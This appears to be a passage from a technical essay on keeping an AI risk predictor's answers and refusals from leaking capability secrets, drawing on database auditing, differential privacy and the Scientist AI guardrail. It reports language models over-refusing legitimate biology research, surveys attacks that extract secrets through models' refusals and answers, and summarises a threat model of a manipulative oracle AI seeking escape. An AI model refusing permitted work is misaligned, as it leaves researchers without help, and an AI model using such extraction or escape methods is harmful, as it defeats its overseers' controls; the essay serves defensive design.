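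### Safer ways to compare

Most of these attacks require the asker to choose both things being compared. If the predictor compares every design with one fixed reference, each comparison is a yes/no verdict whose threshold is the reference's risk. Suppose the reference has a 10% risk and the predictor assesses the 100 designs from the earlier threshold example. It rates 32 of them riskier than the reference, and 16 of those work, so an answer of "riskier" raises the asker's estimate of the chance that a design works from 20% to 50%. Asking again about the same design reveals nothing more.

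The reference should be public because a comparison reveals something about both designs. If the reference were a rival's secret agent, every reply would leak a little about it. Warhead template checks have to hide the reference's measurements, but a predictor's reference can be an ordinary agent with a published design and record. The reference also has to stay the same, because replacing it would let an asker resubmit a design and test it against a second threshold.

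The Scientist AI's guardrail compares releasing an answer with a fixed reference, which is withholding it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues point out that this measures only added risk and assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. A reference agent's own risk also needs to be checked, because "no riskier than the reference" is reassuring only if that risk is acceptable.

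A predictor can also give one-sided answers, replying "no riskier than the reference" or not at all. If it stays silent only when a design is riskier, the asker can read silence as "riskier" and the format hides nothing. The format helps only if the predictor also stays silent about designs it couldn't assess, just as a "not cleared" verdict also covers them.

Reporting ties stops an asker from measuring the effect of small changes, but it doesn't hide large effects. If two estimates are 31.7% and 31.6%, ranking them might reveal the tiny effect of one component, or it might only reflect the predictor's error. If each estimate can be off by up to δ, the order is certain only when the estimates differ by more than 2δ, and the predictor can answer "no clear difference" otherwise. Allowing ties also increases the number of possible replies. Ten designs have 102,247,563 possible rankings with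 ties, so the limit on the information a reply can reveal rises from 21.8 to 26.6 bits. A tie with a reference of known risk also places the design in a narrow band around that risk. Ties are therefore better for comparing two of the asker's own designs, while one-sided statements are better for comparing a design with a reference.

### Conditions that the predictor writes

Suppose the predictor answers "safe if the rehearsal step looks no more than two days ahead". The asker learns which part of the agent makes it dangerous and which setting to change. That part is probably also what makes the agent capable. If the predictor has 1,000 choices for each word, a 20-word condition can carry about 200 bits of information.

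Research on machine-learning models gives some evidence of how much such answers reveal. A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have changed a model's decision, for example "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been £2,000 higher". In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used these explanations to build close copies of hidden models with few queries. Each explanation gives the attacker a point just across the decision boundary, which the decision alone doesn't provide.

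*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, reports that one copied model agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. The test used census records, and the attacker knew only the distribution of each individual feature. Copying was easier when people were given several different explanations, or when the attacker asked for the counterfactual of a counterfactual, which gives points on both sides of the decision boundary. Later attacks recovered some decision trees and simple linear models exactly. These models are far simpler than a predictor that reasons about the world, and copying a model is not the same as learning why an agent works. But a "safe if" answer has the same structure as a counterfactual explanation, and an asker who collects enough of them could map the boundary between safe and unsafe designs.

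### The gap between two conditional probabilities

An asker who can choose the conditions can learn what the predictor believes about a method even if the predictor never names a condition. In the network example, anyone who knows the risk if the method works (70%) and the risk if it fails (10%) can calculate from an overall forecast how likely the predictor thinks the method is to work. Estimating those two figures took designs with a known record, but with a conditional format the asker can get all three numbers by asking for the risk of harm if the method works, if it fails, and with no condition.

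Subtracting one conditional probability from another also shows what a component does. If the risk is 70% with the rehearsal step and 15% without it, the step adds 55 percentage points. The difference can mislead if the condition is only that an agent *has* the step, because agents with it may come from stronger teams. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues also allows interventional questions, which are about what would happen if somebody changed one thing and left the rest alone. A safety engineer needs the answers to find out whether removing a part would help, but a rival can use them to decide which part to copy.

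Rounding to the nearest ten points barely affects the 55-point gap between 70% and 15%, but a single 5% threshold hides it because both get "unsafe". Another option is to let askers set conditions only on the agent's circumstances, such as who approves its actions, and never on its parts or on whether a method works.

### Choosing from a preset list

The designer can also publish a list of conditions before anyone submits a design and have the predictor pick one. With 16 conditions, a reply carries at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and it may carry far less. In an example from *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010), checking one guess at a random 64-bit password has two outcomes but leaks almost nothing, because the guess is nearly always wrong.

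The 4-bit limit holds only if the predictor picks exactly one item. Adding "none of these" raises the limit to 4.09 bits, and allowing any combination of the 16 items raises it to 16 bits. Even four bits are enough to identify one part among a dozen, so a list with items like "limit the rehearsal step" and "shorten the memory" could reveal which part matters. "A person approves every change" reveals less because it suits many designs. However, a list may not include the least burdensome fix, or any fix that works, whereas the predictor could write one for the particular design.

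*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a similar restriction for a different purpose, which is to keep a question-answering AI, or oracle, from escaping. The paper assumes that the oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible output that would persuade somebody to release it. Its proposed low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that the designers believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". The designers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

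The same counting argument applies to leakage, because the number of possible replies limits how much information a reply can carry. This limit leaves a manipulative predictor no room to send a dangerous message. It also limits how far a reply can narrow down the protected fact, even when the predictor is honest and has no goals.

But an answer chosen from a list to prevent manipulation may still reveal capability detail. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking which project on a list of research projects is most likely to succeed. A project's name is unlikely to manipulate anyone, but if the list contains 16 methods for building a powerful agent, the reply names the one most likely to work.

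Splitting a question into parts can defeat a limit on answer length, whether the limit is meant to block dangerous messages or prevent leakage. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that messages of up to 5 bits are safe and that a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer, but they might instead each supply half of a dangerous message. The remedy is to verify the first half before asking for the second. This does not reduce leakage, because two correct halves still identify one answer out of 1,024, and verifying the first half makes the asker more certain of it.

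They also recommend questions whose best answer doesn't change once people hear it. A conditional answer can fail this test. If a company hears "safe if a person approves every change" and drops its other precautions, approval may no longer be enough. Each item on the list should therefore describe a complete arrangement, including the precautions that must stay in place.

### One question in every format

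Suppose the question is whether the network agent will bypass its operators' restrictions within a year, and the company will accept a risk of up to 5%. As before, the predictor can tell from the design whether the method works, and a quarter of designs have an unprotected connection through which outsiders could hijack the agent. Suppose also that requiring human approval for every change cuts the risk sharply unless hijackers can forge the approvals.

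| Type of design | Number in 100 | Risk as submitted | Risk with approval | Cheapest sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, protected | 15 | 70% | 3% | Approval of every change |
| Fails, protected | 60 | 10% | 3% | A check of its permissions |
| Works, unprotected | 5 | 95% | 60% | Approval and a secured connection |
| Fails, unprotected | 20 | 80% | 60% | A permissions check and a secured connection |

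Without the method, the agent's risk would be 15% if protected and 85% if not. The table shows how much each format leaks about whether the method works, and how confident any reply could make an asker who starts out 20% confident that it does.

| Format | Bits about the method | Strongest belief that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the same agent without the method | 0.72 | 100% |
| Comparison with a fixed reference at 30% risk | 0.32 | 50% |
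| One-sided statement with the same reference, if the predictor can't assess 30% of designs | 0.18 | 34% |
| Comparison with a fixed reference at 75% risk | 0 | 20% |
| The same, with ties for differences of up to 10 points | 0.38 | 100% |
| Cheapest sufficient condition, written by the predictor or picked from a list | 0.72 | 100% |
| Yes/no answer to "is the risk below 5% with approval?" | 0 | 20% |

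The last format is the best for a company deciding whether to build. It identifies the 75 designs that the company can build if a person approves every change. None of the designs would have met the 5% limit as submitted. The answer reveals nothing about the method because approval lowers the risk of working and failing designs to the same level. This depends on the designer choosing a safeguard that works equally well for both. If approval were less effective against capable agents, the answer would again reveal information about the method.

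If the predictor picks the least burdensome condition from a list, its reply reveals the entire protected fact in this example. The list limits each reply to 4 bits, but the fact contains only 0.72 bits of information. A list mainly protects facts with many possible values, such as building instructions. The predictor can make a list safer by returning the same condition for every design of a given type, or by choosing conditions that are sufficient whether or not the method works.

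The fixed reference suits a regulator who wants to know whether new agents are worse than one already in use. The 75% reference leaks nothing, for the same reason as the two bands that met at 75%, but allowing ties makes it leak because the answers then separate 95% from 80%. A regulator who doesn't know where the forecasts lie would do better with the one-sided statement, though it leaves more safe designs without a favourable answer. Someone choosing between two of their own designs can use a comparison with ties, unless the designs differ only in the part whose effect is secret.

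Rankings, comparisons of an agent with and without a particular part, and conditions specific to one design are the most useful formats for repairing a dangerous agent because they show what to change. They suit only readers who could be trusted with the capability detail.

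## Deciding when to refuse

Whatever format a designer picks, the predictor can also refuse to answer. A refusal contains no number, ranking or condition, but an asker who knows why the predictor refuses can learn as much from it as from the answer it replaces. Database researchers ran into this problem two decades ago.

### Three numbers that sum to 15

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as totals and averages, while keeping individual entries private. To protect the entries, a program called an auditor can check each new question against the earlier answers and refuse if answering would let the asker work out an entry. In *Simulatable auditing* (2005), Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim studied how to stop the refusals themselves from revealing private information. The journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013).

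*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, includes an example that he credits to Nissim. A database holds three private numbers. The asker requests their sum and gets 15. When the asker then requests the largest number, the auditor refuses.

If the largest number were 7, the answer would have been harmless, because the asker wouldn't know which of the three was 7 or how the other two split the remaining 8. The same is true of any largest number above 5. The largest can't be below 5, because the three sum to 15. The only dangerous answer is therefore 5, which would mean that all three are 5. An auditor that refuses only dangerous answers refuses only in that case, so the refusal reveals all three numbers.

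A refusal can also reveal protected information when combined with an otherwise harmless answer. In another example from the slides, each number lies between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn any of them to within 1. The asker requests the sum of the first two numbers, and the auditor refuses. That sum is dangerous only if it is close enough to 0 or 200 to reveal both numbers to within 1, so the refusal shows that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The asker then requests the sum of the second and third numbers and gets 50. The second number can't be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50. Answering 50 would have been safe without the earlier refusal, but the auditor didn't take that refusal into account.

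### Simulatable auditing

The remedy is to make refusals predictable. An auditor is simulatable if another program, the simulator, can reproduce its decisions from the questions and earlier answers, without seeing the database. The asker has the same information and could run the simulator to predict each refusal, so the refusal reveals nothing about the hidden numbers.

After revealing that three numbers sum to 15, a simulatable auditor has to consider every set of three numbers with that sum. One of these sets is 5, 5 and 5, so the auditor refuses to reveal the largest number whatever the real numbers are, even if they are 1, 4 and 10 and the answer would do no harm.

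The same repair works when the rule limits how confident an attacker can become about a secret. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* starts with a rule that rejects a question if the answer would lead an attacker to assign more than 15% probability to the true secret. Suppose the secret is a woman's age, and the attacker thinks that every age from 21 to 40 is equally likely. The attacker asks whether she is under 25. A "yes" would leave four ages at 25% each, and a "no" would leave sixteen at about 6% each. The rule therefore rejects the question only if she is under 25, so the rejection tells the attacker that she is. The repaired rule rejects a question if the answer for any age she could have would break the limit, so it rejects this one whatever her age is.

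This can lead to many refusals. If the entries are all 0 or 1, the sum for any group might reveal every entry in it. For example, a sum of 2 from two people means that both have a 1. An auditor that refused whenever exposure was possible would refuse every sum. Shmatikov notes that this seems a reason to look at the actual entries, but then the refusals leak information again. The auditor can instead tolerate a small chance of exposure, as long as it calculates that chance from what the asker knows. If each of 20 people is equally likely to have a 0 or a 1, the chance that they all have the same value is about 1 in 524,000, so the auditor can answer.

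The auditor also has to know what the asker knows. Suppose the answers to three questions are x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. If the entries can be any numbers, many combinations fit. If the asker knows that every entry is 0 or 1, the only solution is x = y = 0 and w = z = 1.

### The same mistake in a predictor

A predictor's refusals can be question-based or answer-based. A question-based refusal depends only on the question and the earlier answers, which the asker already knows. An answer-based refusal depends on the hidden answer.

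A designer who wants to hide whether methods work would naturally choose answer-based refusal, because the obvious instruction is to refuse when the answer would reveal the secret. Suppose the predictor for the network agent refuses 90% of the time when the method works and 5% of the time when it doesn't. As before, the asker starts out 20% confident that the method works.

| Reply | Working designs | Failing designs | Belief that the method works |
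|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| Any answer | 2 | 76 | Under 3% |

The refusal multiplies the odds by 18, compared with 7 for an "unsafe" verdict. The rule leaks about 0.44 bits just through whether an answer arrives, twice the 0.21 bits leaked by always giving the plain verdict. If the answers are yes/no verdicts, their content brings the total to about 0.47 bits.

A predictor could keep a record of what its refusals reveal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* takes this approach for databases. Its auditor works out everything that each refusal reveals and takes it into account when judging the next question, which would have prevented the mistake with the sum of 50. This is useful for a series of questions but does less for a predictor's first refusal, because the predictor can update the record only after that refusal has raised the asker's belief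 from 20% to 82%.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

The Scientist AI's guardrail is a refusal rule too. The designers name a harmful event, and the guardrail calculates:

added risk = log-odds of the harm if the system releases the number − log-odds of the harm if it releases nothing

A negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold α, the system returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of the number. Bengio and colleagues encode this refusal as an extra output bit, which an asker can treat like any other.

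The rule is answer-based because the calculation includes the number, so the same question could get a reply if the number were 10% and a refusal if it were 70%. Removing the number from the formula wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the estimates of harm also depend on what the predictor knows and the asker doesn't.

To see what an asker could infer from a refusal, take the predictor that gives a 70% risk to every network agent whose method works and 10% to every one whose method fails. Suppose the harmful event is that somebody builds such an agent and loses control of it within five years, and that its chance is 1% if no prediction is released. Rivals who saw "70%" would learn that the method works, which would raise the chance to 3%, tripling the odds. Seeing "10%" would discourage them and lower the chance to 0.8%. If α corresponds to a doubling of the odds, the guardrail withholds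 every 70% and releases every 10%. An asker who knows this rule can then read "noprediction" as "70%" and be certain that the method works. The guardrail leaks 0.72 bits, exactly as much as the number would have.

"Noprediction" can also suggest that the risk is low. If the harmful event is an accident with the asker's own agent, a low number might be the dangerous one to release because it encourages the asker to build. To interpret the refusal, the asker needs to know which harm the designers chose. Keeping this secret would be difficult because Bengio and colleagues want every release decision to follow explicit, audited criteria.

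They do not discuss this inference, although their formula could account for it. The second term is the chance of harm after the system releases nothing ("noprediction"), and a predictor with a good model of the asker would take into account what the asker concludes from that. Its estimate of that chance would then also rise to 3%, so the added risk would be zero and the guardrail would release the 70%. But if askers know that the guardrail releases such numbers, they no longer have a reason to read a refusal as "70%", and withholding becomes safer again. The rule doesn't resolve this circularity. It also compares only two options for one question, so it can't show that refusing a whole class of questions would be better than either.

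Withholding a prediction is the cautious option, as the guardrail assumes, only if nothing happens when the system returns no prediction. Bengio and colleagues accept that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk, as it does with safety verdicts. If a company takes silence to mean that there is no objection, it will build the 20 designs on which the guardrail withheld a verdict, and 14 of them will be unsafe. The company therefore needs a standing rule that it may not build a design for which the system returns no prediction. Similarly, "noprediction" can trigger a safe fallback policy in the 2026 design.

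### The price of a question-based rule

A question-based guardrail would check every number the predictor might return, given what the asker knows, and refuse if any of them would add too much risk. For the network agent, the possible numbers are 70% and 10%. Since 70% is over the limit, the rule refuses every design of this type, and the refusal reveals nothing.

Suppose the predictor gets 400 questions, 100 about designs like this one and 300 unrelated to any protected fact. The answer-based guardrail refuses 20 questions (5%), while the question-based one refuses 100 (25%). All 80 extra refusals are for designs with a 10% risk, and 72 of these designs are safe. Companies most want to hear about these 80 designs, because the answer would have been fairly good news.

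Tolerating a small chance of a damaging answer, as the database auditor did with the 20 people, would reduce the number of harmless answers refused. It doesn't help here, because the asker gives the method a 20% chance of working, so there is also a 20% chance that the number is 70%. It would help if the asker gave a method a 1% chance and the rule tolerated 5%, because the predictor would then answer. But it would have to answer even when the number was 70%, and one such asker in a hundred would go from 1% to certainty. The designer can't veto these answers at the last minute, since a veto would be an answer-based refusal and would reveal the same thing. A question-based rule therefore refuses many harmless answers and occasionally releases a harmful one.

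A better way to reduce the loss from refusals is to refuse a format instead of the whole question. The rule can follow a published list of formats, ordered from most to least informative, and use the first whose most revealing reply stays under the limit. Suppose the limit is a 50% belief that the method works, and the asker starts at 20%. The exact probability could raise that belief to 100%, and a "safe"/"unsafe" verdict could raise it to 64%, so the rule refuses both formats. It allows "cleared"/"not cleared", which can raise the belief to at most 35%. When the predictor can't settle 30% of designs, this format still clears 55 of the 78 safe ones, while an outright refusal would clear none. The choice of format reveals nothing, because the asker could have predicted it.

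The refusal rule must use only figures the asker could have. If the predictor privately adjusts the 70% and 10% figures after recognising that a method works, the choice of format becomes evidence that it works. One test is to publish the refusal program and let outsiders run it without the predictor. If they can't reproduce its decisions, the rule isn't question-based.

### Uniform, random and merged refusals

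A uniform refusal gives the same non-answer to every question in a class, whether the true answer is yes or no. Examples include the government phrase "neither confirm nor deny" and the Atomic Energy Commission's "no comment". A uniform refusal is question-based as long as the question alone determines the class. "Designs for agents that can change their own code" is a suitable class, but "designs too dangerous to discuss" isn't, because the asker would learn from a refusal that the design is considered dangerous.

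Exceptions undermine a uniform refusal, even when they seem kind. Suppose the predictor refuses to comment on untried methods, but an operator lets it tell people when a design is obviously hopeless, to save them time. If it rules out 40 of every 100 designs this way, and 20 of the 100 would work, all 20 are among the 60 that get a refusal. A refusal therefore raises the asker's belief that a design will work from 20% to 33%.

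Which questions the predictor refuses can also reveal capability detail. If it refuses questions about agents with a rehearsal step but answers questions about agents with a long memory, anyone comparing the two will suspect that rehearsal matters. Refusing a wider class of questions, such as those about any unpublished design, reveals less but leaves more questions unanswered.

Refusing half of all questions at random halves the average leakage from the plain verdict, and the refusals themselves reveal nothing. But an asker who gets "unsafe" still updates to 64%, so the worst case is unchanged. The predictor must also reuse its decision when a question is repeated, or the asker can keep asking until it answers. Random refusal is more useful when the designer sets the probability of answering based on a limit on total leakage.

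Random refusals can also make an answer-based refusal rule less revealing. If the predictor refuses 90% of working designs and 5% of failing ones, and then refuses half of the rest at random, a refusal raises the asker's belief that the design works to 31%, instead of 82% without the random refusals. An answer still lowers that belief to under 3%, because the random refusals remove the same proportion of working and failing designs from those that would have been answered.

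Bengio and colleagues recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large. If the system gives the same reply for "I do not know" and "I will not say", the asker can't tell which one applies, and the system doesn't have to withhold any more answers. Suppose the predictor can't assess 30% of the designs that work and 30% of those that don't. The 90% and 5% rule then leaks 0.31 bits with separate replies and about 0.18 bits with a shared one. The drawback is that an asker whose description was incomplete won't find out that more detail would help.

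The table compares these rules only by what the asker learns from whether an answer arrives, not from the answer's content.

| Rule | Refusals in 100 designs | Belief after a refusal | Belief after an answer | Bits leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based (90% and 5%) | 22 | 82% | 3% | 0.44 |
| The same, merged with "I do not know" | 45 | 41% | 3% | 0.18 |
| The same, with half the rest refused at random | 61 | 31% | 3% | 0.11 |
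| Random refusal of half | 50 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Uniform refusal | 100 | 20% | No answers | 0 |

In the second row, the predictor couldn't have answered 30 of the 45 anyway. Merging is therefore the easiest way to improve an answer-based rule, but the improvement is partial. Like "not cleared", it also depends on the predictor lacking an answer as often for working designs as for failing ones.

If a predictor gives the same reply when it can't estimate a risk and when it won't release its estimate, that reply must be true in both cases. "No prediction" is, but "I do not know" would be a lie in the second case, and a predictor valued mainly for its honesty shouldn't lie.

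### Refusals by current language models

Current language models refuse in sentences, which gives them more ways to leak information. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave models a secret code to protect and told them not to confirm or deny guesses. Most disclosed the code, and one gave replies that an attacker might be able to use to test for the secret. An instruction to neither confirm nor deny is therefore much weaker protection than a program that can return only one symbol.

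Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, counted 52 leaks of protected values in 895 adversarial trials. In 27 of the 52, the model declined to provide the value but quoted it in the refusal. The leaks were concentrated in a few of the nine configurations, and three never leaked, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general. But counting refusals is a poor measure of secrecy, because in these trials it would have recorded more than half of the leaks as successes.

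Refusing too much also hinders legitimate work, and in biology the problem can be large. In 2026 tests of 16 set-ups of current models, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on legitimate research tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks that concealed a hazard. Many set-ups refused legitimate work about as often as hazardous work, or more often, so their refusals inconvenienced researchers without distinguishing them from attackers.

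Most of those refusals came from filters that acted before the model started to reason, and models that had room to reason showed some potential to find more of the real threats. A question-based rule for a predictor can analyse the question at length instead of applying a crude filter like these, as long as the analysis uses only what the asker could know.

### Refusing some askers and not others

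The obvious way to avoid refusing everybody is to refuse only the people who would misuse the answer. A predictor could ask who they are, what the design is for and why they need a verdict. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) argues that such checks can't go below a certain level of help to attackers, and its reasoning applies to a predictor as well:

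1. An attacker sends the same request as a legitimate user, claims the same purpose and gives the same answers to any follow-up questions.
2. The safeguard has identical evidence about both, so it gives each possible reply with the same probability to both.
3. Any mixture of replies that is useful enough for the legitimate user therefore gives the attacker whatever help that mixture contains. The smallest amount of help that any sufficiently useful mixture gives is the floor.

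Suppose a predictor can refuse to answer, give a verdict of "cleared" or "not cleared", or give the exact probability. On a scale from 0 to 1, these replies are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to a safety reviewer, and 0, 0.1 and 0.8 to a rival laboratory. If the designer wants reviewers to get an average value of 0.75, the mixture that gives the rival the least is the verdict half the time and the probability half the time. The rival then gets 0.45, and questioning users beforehand cannot reduce this, because the rival can copy the reviewer's answers.

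A better answer format will lower the floor. If the designer adds a reply worth 0.75 to the reviewer and 0.2 to the rival, the floor drops to 0.2. Because the floor depends on which replies are available, a designer who can't tell askers apart should work on the format instead of on better questions about intent. The proof that the floor is above zero assumes that every reply useful to a legitimate user is also useful to some attacker. As far as the method is concerned, this assumption does not hold for the network agent's yes/no answer to "is the risk below 5% with approval?", because the answer revealed nothing about whether the method works.

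The floor on how much help attackers get assumes the worst case, in which they imitate legitimate users perfectly. Real attackers may imitate them badly, and checking their stories will then stop some of them. The floor can also be too small to matter, since the proof shows only that it is above zero. But where every useful reply helps attackers, a designer can't have all three of useful answers, access for everyone and a guarantee that attackers get less help than the floor.

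Of these, open access is the easiest to give up. The designer can require a trusted credential, meaning evidence that an attacker can't copy and that predicts what the holder will do with the answer. A laboratory's confirmed membership of a safety programme might qualify, but a stated job title wouldn't. If some holders misuse their answers, even a genuine credential lowers the floor without removing it. Refusing people without a credential is also question-based. Askers already know whether they have one, so the refusal reveals nothing about the design.

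## Limiting what many answers reveal together

A refusal rule applied to each question separately can allow every question in a long series and still reveal the protected fact, because the small leaks from each answer add up. Limiting the total leak requires either adding noise to the answers or capping how many the asker gets, and both make the predictor less useful.

### How small leaks add up

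Suppose an agent has 20 on/off settings, giving 1,048,576 possible versions, and only one version works and is dangerous. An asker who submits versions one at a time needs about half a million verdicts, on average, to find it. If the predictor also accepts questions about groups, such as "is any version with setting 1 switched on unsafe?", each answer halves the list, and twenty answers leave a single version. A format should therefore accept only one finished design per question. A search then takes more questions but is still possible, because designs that are nearly right may be nearly as dangerous, and verdicts on them show the asker which changes bring a design closer to the working version.

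Near-identical questions can undo rounding in the same way. Suppose the predictor will say only whether the network agent's risk is below 20%, but the asker can choose the period. The risk grows with the period, so at some number of days the answer changes from yes to no. Nine questions are enough to find that day within a year, since each one halves the range. If the answer changes at day 68 and the risk builds up at a steady rate, the asker can calculate the risk for the whole year:

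1 − 0.8^(365/68) = 70%

Each answer revealed only which side of 20% the risk was on, but together the answers gave the asker the exact forecast, which in this example proves that the method works. Fixing the period in advance prevents this, but the designer also has to exclude compound statements. "The agent causes harm and this coin lands heads" has half the risk of the original statement, so it moves the threshold just as a shorter period does.

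Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that the number of queries an attacker must send a language model falls roughly in inverse proportion to the information in each reply.

### Differential privacy for a single verdict

In its original form, differential privacy compares two databases that differ in one person's record and requires every possible answer to be almost as likely with either. A predictor has no such records, so its designer needs something else to vary. The Pufferfish framework of Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala allows for this. It compares two worlds that differ in a secret, and the designer specifies three things:

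- the possible secrets;
- the pairs of secrets that an asker shouldn't be able to tell apart, such as "the method works" and "the method fails";
- the beliefs that an asker might hold about how everything else depends on the secret.

The format meets the guarantee if, for every reply, every pair and every belief on the list,

P(reply | method works) ≤ e^ε × P(reply | method fails)

and the same holds with the two worlds swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and e^ε is a cap on the odds factor. With an epsilon of 0 the reply reveals nothing, and with an epsilon of 1 it can multiply the asker's odds by at most 2.7.

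The simplest way to meet such a guarantee is to flip some verdicts at random. Suppose the predictor flips the true verdict with probability 1/4. It then calls an unsafe design "unsafe" 75% of the time and a safe design "unsafe" 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1.

In the network example, the true verdict is "unsafe" for 70% of working designs and 10% of failing ones. After the flips, 60% of working designs get "unsafe" (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), and so do 30% of failing ones (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25). The odds factor falls from 7 to 2, so an "unsafe" verdict raises the asker's belief that the method works from 20% to only 33%.

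The cap also applies to askers with extra knowledge. A plain "unsafe" raised the confidence of the careful asker who had tested for ordinary faults from 20% to 94%. With the flips, the same answer raises it to only 36%. No asker who starts at 20% can get past 43%, whatever else they know about how safety relates to the method.

The price is that the verdict is wrong a quarter of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other flip rates.

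| Chance of a flip | Epsilon | Belief after "unsafe" | Highest belief possible from 20% | Unsafe designs among those marked "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 62% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 48% | 69% | 3% |
| 25% | 1.1 | 33% | 43% | 9% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 24% | 27% | 16% |

Without a verdict, 22% of designs would be unsafe, compared with 9% of those judged "safe", so the verdict is still useful, though not to a company that accepts at most a 5% risk. A 10% flip rate would meet that company's limit, but the guarantee would then allow a belief as high as 69%.

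If the main worry is that a verdict will encourage somebody to build, the noise can be applied only to safe designs. The predictor gives "not cleared" to every unsafe design and to half of the safe ones, chosen at random. "Cleared" is then always correct. Every design has at least a 50% chance of "not cleared", so that reply can at most double anyone's odds that the method works, and in the example it raises the asker's belief to 28%. However, the predictor fails to clear 39 of the 78 safe designs, and there is no limit on how much "cleared" can reveal. If every working design were unsafe, "cleared" would prove that the method fails.

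### Why the noise has to stay fixed

If the predictor decides anew each time whether to flip the verdict, an asker can submit the same design eleven times and take the majority answer, which matches the true verdict 97% of the time. The same question must therefore always get the same noise. Even if the predictor has no memory, the surrounding software could do this without keeping a record by calculating the flip from the question and a secret key.

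*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this matters. It tests tools that disguise a firm's prices and costs before a prompt goes to a cloud language model, for example by replacing them with random numbers in the same order. The researchers invented firms with known figures, then tried to recover each firm's profit margin to within 5 percentage points using the disguised prompts, the disguise algorithm and general statistics about the sector.

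With one prompt, the attacker did at most 4.4 points better than guessing from the sector statistics for three of the four disguises. But when a firm asked 16 questions about the same numbers and the tool drew a new secret each time, recovery under the order-preserving disguise rose from 25.0% to 59.4%. Li and colleagues then tested an attacker that could exploit both new and reused secrets. Over 16 questions, that attacker gained 30.0 points when the tool drew new secrets and 0.6 points when it reused a single one.

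A simpler disguise in the study, which multiplies a price by a random number between 0.1 and 10, shows why. After one prompt, the largest price consistent with what the attacker has seen is 100 times the smallest, but after 16 prompts with new multipliers, it is typically only about 1.7 times. Reusing the same multiplier reveals nothing more after the first prompt. Li and colleagues prove more generally that, with one fixed secret, the whole history reveals no more than a single complete view of the disguised numbers. That view can still reveal too much. If a firm multiplies all its prices and costs by the same number, an attacker can calculate its exact margins.

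The firms were synthetic and the secrets were numbers, so the percentages don't apply to AI designs. But the lesson about testing should carry over, since someone who checked these disguises one prompt at a time would have passed most of them.

One tool in the study had a subtler fault. It set the range of its noise according to the size of the private number, so some outputs were possible when the number was 99 but impossible when it was 100, and no finite epsilon can bound that difference. A predictor that added more noise to verdicts on promising designs would have the same fault, as does answer-based refusal.

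Fixed noise stops an asker from averaging it out by repeating the same question, but the asker can rename a component, resubmit the design and get a new flip. Small changes like this don't prevent averaging. In the study of linked prompts, the attacker kept most of the gains even when the firm's numbers drifted by up to 5% between questions. The software could tie the flip to a broad description of the design, such as its method and safeguards, so that near copies share it. But an unlucky flip would then apply to all of them, and a developer who repairs a real fault may keep getting "unsafe".

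### How epsilons add

If each reply has independent noise, the epsilons add. Three flipped verdicts at ln 3 each have a total epsilon of 3 × ln 3, so together they can multiply the asker's odds by at most 27. Suppose an asker submits three quite different designs that use the same untested method and gets "unsafe" for all three. If the method is the only thing that links the designs, each verdict doubles the odds that the method works, and the asker's belief that it works rises from 20% to 67%. Three plain verdicts would have raised it to about 99%.

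Because epsilons add across verdicts, a reasonable budget covers few of them. If the asker starts at 20% confidence and the designer never wants that to pass 50%, the odds can grow by a factor of at most 4, so the total epsilon is ln 4, or about 1.4. That allows one verdict with a flip rate of one in four, with a little left over. Spread over four verdicts, the same budget requires a flip rate of 41%, which makes each one barely better than a coin toss.

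The sum can fail for guarantees of the Pufferfish type if the replies have no noise of their own. Suppose the asker thinks there is an even chance that an agent's permissions list has a fault, and that this has nothing to do with whether the method works. They put two questions to the predictor and get exact answers:

1. Is exactly one of these true: the method works, or the permissions list has a fault?
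2. Does the permissions list have a fault?

Each answer alone has an epsilon of 0 for the method, because "yes" is equally likely whether or not the method works, but the answers together fully reveal whether it works. Independent flips avoid this problem because every reply then has a probability of between 25% and 75% in every possible world, so it can't multiply anyone's odds by more than 3, no matter what they have already heard. A designer who relies on a calculated epsilon instead of noise has to calculate it for the whole set of answers.

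### Charging mainly for alarms

Most designs in a long review programme may be unremarkable, so counting a full privacy loss for each "below the limit" reply seems wasteful. AboveThreshold, a standard algorithm in differential privacy, has a fixed privacy loss for a whole run of such replies. The designer first needs Δ, the most the protected fact can change any single risk estimate. The algorithm adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and has a scale equal to the average size of the noise.

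1. Add noise of scale 2Δ/ε to the threshold, once, and keep the result secret.
2. For each question, add new noise of scale 4Δ/ε to the risk estimate.
3. If the noisy estimate is below the noisy threshold, reply "below" and wait for the next question.
4. Otherwise reply "above" and stop.
5. To continue, draw new noise for the threshold and pay another ε.

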